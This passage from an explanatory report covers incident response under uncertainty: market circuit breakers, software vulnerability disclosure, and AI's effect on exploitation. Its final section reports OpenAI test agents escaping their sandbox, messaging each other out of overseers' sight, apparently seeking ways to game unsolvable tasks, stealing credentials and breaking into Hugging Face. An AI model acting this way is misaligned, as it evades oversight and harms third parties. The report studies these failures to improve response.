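The exchanges could not easily have made the decision for Knight, since only Knight could see its total position. The single-share circuit breakers of 2012 did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the day. Knight was also losing money by repeatedly buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, which can ruin a dealer while the share price barely moves. Regulators did identify 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

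A rule adopted in 2010 already required dealers to check orders before sending them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists what the checks must catch: mistaken orders, duplicates, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it. After 45 minutes the account held positions of more than $6.6 billion, so at the average rate it passed the limit in about one second. An automatic block would have stopped the buildup at that point. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

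Most of the trades stood because the number of stocks affected meant that the 30% threshold applied, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Other traders had dealt with Knight in good faith, and because the threshold was published, they could rely on keeping what they had bought.

### When halts do harm

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after a sell-off in China, and the single-share rules triggered 1,278 halts. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. One estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* is that these funds accounted for about 85% of the halts.

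A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when its price falls below that value and sell the underlying shares. That morning, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the shares that the funds held. Traders could neither tell what a fund was worth nor sell its holdings, so many stopped buying. The funds' prices collapsed, which triggered trading pauses that made the funds even harder to value. The delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, since the price of a large fund holding Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although Nasdaq had no such delays.

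Under a rule that took effect in China on 1 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5% soon after 13:00. The fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached 7% only about a minute after the restart, and the market closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

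Chinese officials blamed the "magnet effect". Suppose an investor needs cash by the afternoon, the index is down 6%, and trading will stop at 7%. She may sell at once in case she can't sell later, and her sale brings the halt closer. If enough people do this, the rule helps cause the fall it was meant to contain. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the economists Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even when every trader behaves sensibly. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it.

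The magnet effect is hard to measure, because any market that falls 7% must already have been falling when it was down 6%. A fair test has to compare the fall with an equally bad one where no halt was near. Studies of single shares disagree. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak signs of this at the lower limit, where panic should be greatest. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain. Taiwan's limits lasted all day, while a Spanish share that hit its limit went into an auction of about five minutes, which gave traders less reason to rush.

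The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The index never reached the second threshold, and a working group of exchanges and brokers found no significant rush to sell as it approached the first. However, on three of the four days the market fell 7% within minutes of opening, which left little time for a rush to develop. The designs of the US and Chinese breakers make a stronger comparison. After the first halt, the US index could fall another six percentage points before the next one, compared with two in China, where the second halt lasted until the following day.

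China's circuit breaker probably sped up selling between the 5% fall that paused trading and the 7% fall that closed the market for the day. But investors already had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index fell another 5% on 11 January 2016, after the circuit breaker was suspended.

### Three false reports

None of the best-known false news reports of recent years moved the US market enough to trigger a market-wide halt. How long people took to establish that a report was false depended on what it claimed.

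| | White House explosions, 23 April 2013 | Pentagon explosion, 22 May 2023 | Tariff pause, 7 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market starts to react | 13:08 | 10:06 | about 10:10 |
| Movement | Dow down about 1% in two minutes | Dow down about 0.2% in four minutes | S&P 500 from a heavy loss to a gain of 3.4% |
| Denial, after the reaction began | about 2 minutes | 21 minutes | about 25 minutes |
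| Recovery, after the reaction began | about 5 minutes | 7 minutes | most of the gain gone in about half an hour |

In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Investors who held their shares had recovered their losses five minutes later, but those who sold during the dip lost money to the buyers. The Associated Press could deny the report almost at once because its staff knew they had not written it, and reporters were inside the White House.

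Ten years later, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show smoke beside the Pentagon. It spread through accounts that had paid for Twitter's verification mark, including one that imitated the news company Bloomberg. Share prices had recovered by 10:13, before the local fire department published its denial at 10:27. Traders did not have to wait for the authorities, because an explosion at the Pentagon would have produced other pictures and reports within minutes, and none came. They also had a financial reason to check quickly, since anyone who realised before the rest that the picture was fake could buy shares at a discount, which pushes the price back up. A reader who debunks a post on social media earns no comparable profit, and the correction does not reach everyone who saw the post.

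The tariff report was false good news, and it came after markets had fallen for days over President Trump's new import taxes. On the morning of 7 April 2025, posts on X claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The claim seems to have come from a television interview in which Hassett had said nothing so definite. The business channel CNBC broadcast the headline, and the news agency Reuters then repeated it, citing CNBC. A trader who saw the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters might have thought that three sources had confirmed it independently. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, rose about eight percentage points from its low to its high before the White House called the report fake.

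This check took longer because the claim concerned what the president was thinking, which only the White House could refute, rather than a building that others could look at. The claim was also plausible, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries but not China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. Traders who had bought on the false headline and kept their shares made a profit.

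A market-wide circuit breaker could not have helped on 7 April, because only falls trigger it. The price bands for single shares apply to both rises and falls, but they move with the average price of the last five minutes, so a share's price can change a lot in small steps without leaving the bands. Lower thresholds would halt trading after more false reports, but also on many ordinary days. A 1% trigger would have halted trading in 2013, but only at about the time the denial appeared.

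Exchanges can respond better to false news about a single company, because they can suspend trading in its shares while the company responds. In August 2000, a forged press release about the technology company Emulex cut its share price by more than half in about 15 minutes. Nasdaq stopped trading, the company denied the story, and the shares regained most of the loss the same day. Such a halt is reversible and directly tied to verification, but it depends on having someone who can confirm or deny the story. AI also makes such forgeries easier to produce, and The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) describes deepfakes as worsening an existing problem of false stories in the markets.

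### Why trading is easy to stop

Price is a good trigger for a trading halt because exchanges measure it continuously and a sudden change in it is close to being the harm itself. Few other incidents have such a good trigger. The number of tweets about the Macron leaks, for instance, was a poor guide to the harm. Even in finance, the trigger has to match the fault. Share prices were a poor substitute for the limit Knight needed on its own holdings.

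Each US stock has a listing exchange with the authority to pause trading in it, and all other exchanges must comply. This prevents the problem of 2010, when sellers could move from an exchange that had slowed trading to one that had not. The authority and the conditions for using it are set in advance, so nobody has to find a manager or call a meeting. Software agents that run on several companies' computers have no equivalent of a listing exchange.

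Exchanges can also undo trades, because the shares and the money do not change hands until the next business day. But cancellation can harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader in the 2010 flash crash bought a share for $10 after its price collapsed from $40, then resold it for $38. Cancelling only the purchase would leave her owing a share that she must buy for about $40. Some firms stopped trading that afternoon partly because they feared this, which removed buyers when they were most needed. Fixed thresholds reduce that fear, but they also let everyone know exactly where trading will stop, which makes a magnet effect possible.

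Overnight trading will have weaker protection. Major US exchanges are due to start it late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets fixed price bands from 21:00 to 04:00. The lower band is normally 20% below the day's closing price or the last evening price at 19:45, whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closed at $100 and rose to $110 in the evening, it could trade between $80 and $132. No bands apply from 04:00 to 09:30, so prices can adjust to company announcements. Nasdaq's rules on clearly erroneous trades do cover its night session, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*.

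Trading does not pause automatically when an overnight price reaches a band. The listing exchange may choose to halt the share, but the share then stays closed until at least 04:00. A halt at 22:00 therefore lasts at least six hours, 72 times as long as a five-minute daytime pause. Suppose that leaving a false report unchecked would do 99 times as much harm as a needless five-minute pause. By the rule for acting before verification, a 1% chance that the report is false justifies the short pause. If the harm from a needless halt grows in proportion to its length, a six-hour halt requires a chance of about 42%. Fewer people trade at night, but that reduces the harm from both a false report and a needless halt, so it changes the threshold little. An exchange that sees a picture of an explosion at 22:00 would have good reason to wait for confirmation, although fewer people are awake then to provide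 it.

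## Disclosure and repair of software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, for example to steal data or take control of a computer. No one can stop a faulty program on millions of computers at once, the way a stock exchange can pause all trading in a share, so each owner has to install the repair separately. Owners need to hear about the flaw to protect themselves, but the announcement also alerts attackers.

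### From private report to installed repair

Most researchers and software makers deal with this conflict through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing the flaw only after a repair or an agreed deadline. It usually goes like this:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maker.
2. The maker confirms it and works out which versions have it.
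3. Developers write and test a repair, or patch, while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. This period is the embargo.
4. The maker releases the patch and describes the flaw publicly, with a number from a shared international catalogue.
5. Users work out whether they have the software, test the patch and install it.

Once a software flaw is published, attackers no longer have to find it themselves. They have a description of it and can see from the patch what the developers changed. They can then attack any computer that does not yet have the patch. A flaw that attackers find before the maker knows about it is called a "zero-day".

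### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that records what other software does. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In late 2021 it turned out to contain a flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server. The dates below come mainly from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents.

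| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw privately to Apache |
| 29–30 November | Developers start discussing a repair on a public website |
| 1–2 December | Earliest known use of the flaw, apparently a test of the engineer's demonstration |
| 5–6 December | The repair enters the public source code, and Apache prepares a trial version |
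| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the patch |
| 13 December | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opens a public list of affected products |
| 14 December | Apache patches another serious flaw in Log4j |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency order to civilian federal agencies |
| 18 December | Apache releases a third patch |
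| 23 December | Agencies' deadline to protect affected systems |
| 28 December | Apache releases a fourth patch |

Apache released the patch 16 days after the private report and about a day after the flaw became public. It had decided that an embargo was impractical for such widely used software, so its developers worked in the open. The WeChat post analysed the trial version, and the Board thought it reasonable to suppose, but could not confirm, that the company or someone connected with it had discovered the flaw there. If so, working in the open revealed the flaw before ordinary users could install the patch.

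One technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable servers less than two hours after publication. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare counted 400 attempts a second. Many of these came from researchers looking for vulnerable servers so they could warn the owners. Another company, Akamai, traced only about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious sources. Defenders therefore had trouble distinguishing attacks from researchers' scans.

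The order, CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021), came eight days after the exposure and gave agencies six more days to comply. They had to find every affected system that accepted data from the internet, then update it, apply a temporary safeguard or take it off the network. They also had to assume that attackers had already broken in, and search for them. CISA told agencies to act before they had verified a break-in, which made sense because a missed intruder could do far more harm than an unnecessary search.

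Much of the delay came from finding where Log4j was in use. Apache keeps no list of its users, and the component is often built into a product that is itself part of a larger one. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of one person's full-time work. The Board found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, but also that nobody collects reliable figures.

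The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Downloads give a rough idea of the decline. The software company Sonatype found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. By 2025 the share was about 13%, or some 40 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. Automated systems download the same component repeatedly, so this is not a count of exposed servers. But safe versions had been available for almost four years, so a shortage of patches cannot explain the figure.

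### React2Shell

In late 2025 a flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites, received the maximum severity score of 10, as Log4Shell had. Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November, according to React's security notice (2025). Researchers at Meta confirmed it the next day, and developers had a patch on 1 December. They then worked with hosting companies on temporary protections before publishing the flaw and the patch together on 3 December.

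The attacks still began within hours, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. By 11 December the company's filters had recorded 582 million suspicious requests, a total that includes researchers' scans. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, describes one organisation that several groups of attackers hit within a short time.

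It was hard to check whether a particular website was vulnerable. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025), the flaw's discoverer writes that a genuine public demonstration of the attack began to circulate only after about 30 hours. Before that, people shared fakes that did not use the real flaw, and anyone who tested a website with one could wrongly conclude that the site was safe. Some scanners also flagged websites that hosting companies had already shielded. Davidson advised anyone in doubt to patch. Installing an unnecessary patch is usually little trouble, so owners could skip the check.

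Coordination worked better than for Log4j. The time from private report to patch fell from 16 days to four, and some users had protection from the moment of publication. The time from publication to the first attacks hardly changed, because it was already only hours in 2021. Both flaws were exceptionally dangerous and easy to exploit, so they are a poor guide to how quickly attackers attack ordinary ones.

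### How long users have

Google's security researchers measure the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. A negative figure means that attacks came first. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025 but does not say how many flaws the estimate covers. The Zero Day Clock project counts from public disclosure instead. IT Brief UK reports its averages as almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025 and −8 hours as of 23 July 2026.

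One very early attack can make these averages misleading. Suppose attackers first use four flaws one day after the patch and a fifth 39 days before it. The average is −7 days, yet a user who patched within a day would have been in time for four of the five flaws. The averages also cover only flaws with a known attack. If a project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the average for the newest year will always be too short, because it leaves out first attacks that have yet to happen, such as one ten months after a June disclosure.

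VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups flaws by disclosure date and marks the periods that are still incomplete. It found early exploitation "holding steady rather than accelerating" in the first half of 2026. For planning, the share of attacks that start within a fixed time is more useful than an average. The security company Rapid7 found in its report on the third quarter of 2026 that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

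Organisations take far longer than a week to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an analysis by the credit-rating company Moody's of flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026.

| Source | Period measured | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Kutscher | patch to first attack | exploited flaws, 2025 | mean of −7 days |
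| Zero Day Clock, in IT Brief UK | disclosure to first detected attack | exploited flaws, to July 2026 | mean of −8 hours |
| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | disclosure to start of exploitation | exploited flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
| Moody's, in Poireault | disclosure to installed repair | exploited flaws | median of 87 days |
| Moody's, in Poireault | disclosure to installed repair | flaws with no known attacks | median of 107 days |

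If organisations installed patches at a steady rate and half had finished after 87 days, only about 5% would have finished after a week. Organisations probably deal with the worst flaws faster than that. But knowing that attackers were using a flaw shortened the median patching time by only 20 days, which suggests that most of the delay comes from finding, testing and scheduling rather than from doubt about the danger.

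Once attackers are inside, they can also move faster than they used to. Kutscher reports that intruders stayed unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025. In 2022 the first intruder typically took more than eight hours to hand access to another criminal group, which might then lock the victim's files for ransom. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, so a security team can no longer count on having a working day to investigate a minor alarm.

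### What AI changes

AI helps people find many more software flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article on the company's threat research, that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. If no month fell below January's total, attackers used fewer than one in 250 of the new flaws. An organisation that treats every disclosure as an emergency will therefore spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

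Google's researchers attributed the rise mainly to flaws that already had patches. That is more encouraging than the negative averages, because a patch can protect someone only if it exists before the attack. It also means that slow installation is harming users more. In November, Laurente-Ticong (*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI system built to turn security patches into exploits.

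Organisations may have only a few days to repair a disclosed flaw before attackers use it. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 one person set several hundred AI agents to attack a program that manages printers. The agents, which ran on a cheap model with openly available weights, used two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The article appeared in the newsletter of a venture capital firm, which may profit from alarm about security, but its figures come from the monitoring company GreyNoise.

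AI can also shorten the period before publication. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, although he knew only roughly what the flaw concerned. An embargo that hides the details but reveals the subject may no longer protect anyone. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes another embargo that failed within hours because outsiders had independently found and published the same kind of flaw. Users had no patch, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

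Independent discovery weakens the case for a long embargo. Suppose other people find a given flaw at a steady rate, once in 300 days on average. There is then about a 26% chance that someone finds it during a 90-day embargo. If AI raises the rate to once in 30 days, the chance is 95%, and even a one-week embargo carries a 21% risk. These rates are invented, and the true ones surely differ between obscure and popular programs. But if AI lets many more people find flaws, a deadline that used to be sensible may become much too long.

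Criminals can use AI to find zero-days too. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case. A group had used AI to develop an attack on a popular administration tool and planned to launch it on a large scale. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and the criminals' mistakes probably limited the damage. AI agents have also carried out attacks that no criminal ordered, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

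More reports also mean more checking for the people who maintain software, many of them volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a free file-transfer program, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 after AI-written submissions, most of them wrong, overwhelmed them. A false report can take hours to disprove while real ones wait. Better AI systems produce fewer false reports, but then maintainers have more real flaws to repair. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of patches in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026.

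AI can also write patches. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes per task on average. Current systems are much stronger. AI may reduce step three of coordinated disclosure from weeks to hours, but this helps little if a company then takes 87 days to install the patch.

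### Deadlines and lists

A disclosure deadline stops a maker from postponing a repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. Since July 2025 it has also named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. This warns companies that build on the product, but Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a hint can now help an attacker too. A product's name alone reveals less than he knew, so the policy is still defensible for large products with many possible flaws.

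CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities speeds up repair. Each entry has a date by which civilian federal agencies must repair the flaw. When CISA introduced the catalogue in November 2021, it normally allowed two weeks for recent flaws, and it can shorten this in an emergency. Agencies no longer have to debate whether a listed flaw matters, which removes most of the decision delay. The catalogue also directs effort to the small minority of flaws that attackers use. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, and by Rapid7's figures most exploitation starts well before a two-week deadline would expire.

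Neither measure helps an organisation that doesn't know what software it has. After Log4Shell, the Board recommended better tools for making a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components inside a product. With accurate lists, an agency could have searched for Log4j in minutes. Preparing them takes work before an incident, when nobody can say which component will matter.

### Reporting flaws to governments

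Since 11 September 2026 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. AI incident laws set separate deadlines.

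In October 2023, while the law was still being negotiated, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that the law would give many government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws. Thieves or spies could steal the list, and governments could use it for their own hacking. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 27 national teams had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%.

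Events in China and the United States show that the worry is reasonable. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to the government, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was concerned that this might give officials early access to flaws they could exploit. According to the Chinese government, Alibaba told the responsible ministry about Log4Shell on 13 December 2021, 19 days after it had told Apache. Press reports said that the government punished the company for the delay. The Board asked about this but got no answer. In the United States, by most accounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own operations until someone stole its attack tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry worm used the flaw to spread around the world. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, but the victims had not installed it.

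Defenders of the European duty usually reply that it covers only flaws that attackers already know about. This is only partly convincing, because a flaw known to one careful spy agency does far less harm than one known to every criminal, as the Japanese victim of several simultaneous attackers discovered. A stronger defence is that the 24-hour warning need not explain how the flaw works, and that national teams may delay passing on a report for security reasons. Officials can use a brief warning to look for other victims and prepare advice. It makes sense to tell few people about a flaw until a patch or other protection is ready, and then to tell many more immediately.

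It is not yet clear how much time the duty saves, because the law has been in force too briefly to show whether reporting speeds up repairs. Apache learned of the Log4Shell attacks on 9 December 2021, so such a rule would have required a warning by the 10th, when Apache published the patch anyway. The rule would help more with a maker that discovers attacks and keeps quiet about them, but it cannot shorten the time before the maker notices them.

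### When a fast update does the damage

Automatic updates remove the delay while each user decides whether to install a fix, because installation is the default. Browsers and phones have worked this way for years. However, a mistake in an automatic update also reaches every user, faster than most attackers could reach them.

CrowdStrike makes security software that companies install to detect break-ins. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' Windows computers new instructions for recognising certain attacks. The instructions had 21 fields, but the software supplied data for only 20. CrowdStrike's automated check did not catch the mismatch, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing item. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights,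 and hospitals postponed appointments.

Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. It took about ten days to restore nearly all of them. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of CrowdStrike's program, but that setting did not apply to the detection instructions.

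If CrowdStrike had staged the release, sending the update to 1% of the affected computers and waiting 78 minutes before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates. Waiting leaves computers exposed for longer when attackers are already at work, but an hour or two is little compared with the weeks most organisations take to install a patch by hand.

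Cloudflare made a similar mistake while responding to React2Shell, as Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) describes. On 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was changing its filters to protect customers from the flaw, one change reached its whole network within seconds and caused errors on websites that accounted for 28% of its traffic. Engineers reversed the change, ending the outage after about 25 minutes. They could do this quickly because Cloudflare's own servers were still working. An update that can disable the computer it runs on therefore needs a slower release than one its maker can reverse remotely.

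### Flaws in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can repair the flaw. If the flaw is in a widely used encryption method, there is no single maker to notify, and repairing it may mean replacing the method in every product that relies on it, which can take years.

HAWK was an easy case because nobody had deployed it. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example,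 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

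Restricting the findings is a form of embargo, and it may be justified if replacing a method takes years. Pausing the research is harder to justify, because defenders cannot start replacing a method until someone knows it is weak. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, on the grounds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

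The cost of the HAWK attack supports her view, since many governments and companies with a comparable model could afford the $100,000. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that openly available models trail the leading ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. If the gap is similar in cryptography, then by the middle of 2027 many others may be able to find weaknesses that only the leading companies can find today.

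## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Its staff had already seen several signs, the first in May, that agents were getting around the limits of their environment.

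The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its public products. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly, also took part.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

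In August OpenAI published a technical report that times many of the events to the minute. Times here are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| about 26 May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident and take the affected service offline |
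| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face establish that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down the work it knows of that uses the research model and its relatives |
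| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version and shuts it down |

The agents left their messages for one another in a shared service that was meant only to supply them with software packages. This let hundreds of agents work together, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. They apparently did not discover that the agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before. People expect a hacking test to produce hacking, which may explain why on-call staff let the activity continue.

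The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found the administrator access and opened an incident at 19:50. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI also told the service's maker about the flaw the agents had used. This quick repair did not change the agents' habit of cooperating. Responders had found the agents' message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

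Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day, at 00:06 on 8 July. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw to go further, and set up a new message board the same day.

### Where the time went

OpenAI lost time at every stage.

| Interval | Length | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | about a month | Verification: a team saw the misbehaviour, but nobody established how serious it was |
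| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Decision: responders had traced the activity, and staff let the test run |
| 8 July, 00:06, to 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days | Detection: nobody noticed the new internet access or the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Verification and decision together |
| 19 July, 17:37, to 23 July | about 4 days | Execution: responders stopped the tests and then the related work |
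| 23 to 29 July | 6 days | Execution: one version of the model was still in use |

The first two labels are debatable. If the team that saw the misbehaviour in May had no power to stop a test, the delay still counts as detection, because nobody able to respond had noticed. In June the responders knew what the agents were doing but not how much access they had, so their verification was incomplete. In both cases, though, someone at OpenAI had evidence of the problem and the company did not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

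The June decision looks wrong under the rule for acting before verification. An escape could do far more harm than a needless pause, so even a small chance of an escape justified pausing. Responders had just found agents moving through the network in a way nobody had intended.

But a pause on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and repaired the flaw it had found, but the agents found another way out soon after the tests resumed. An earlier pause would have helped only if staff had used it to learn why the agents were misbehaving.

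The message board held a strong clue that agents were looking for other ways to pass tasks they could not solve honestly. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. When OpenAI later analysed the board, these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Anyone who had checked in June which tasks the earlier messages discussed might have noticed the same pattern, and OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks before restarting the test.

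OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own research computers, not Hugging Face. A security monitoring tool detected unusual requests at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying computers, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, so the agents made much of their progress after the alert.

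Some of these agents ran on a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first agents would therefore not have been enough, because responders also had to remove what those agents had left. In the early hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board.

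The last delay was in execution. OpenAI could not immediately find every copy of what it wanted to stop. Knight Capital's engineers at least knew which program was losing money, whereas OpenAI had tests, training runs and several versions of a model spread over a large research network. It is now building a tool to find and halt tests by type.

### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion

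Hugging Face itself ended the attack. Agents first obtained confidential data from its servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, more than 43 of the 58 hours had passed before anyone knew what was happening. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security systems produced signals over the weekend, but the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have, and nobody connected them in time. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually did. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes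 on any day of the week.

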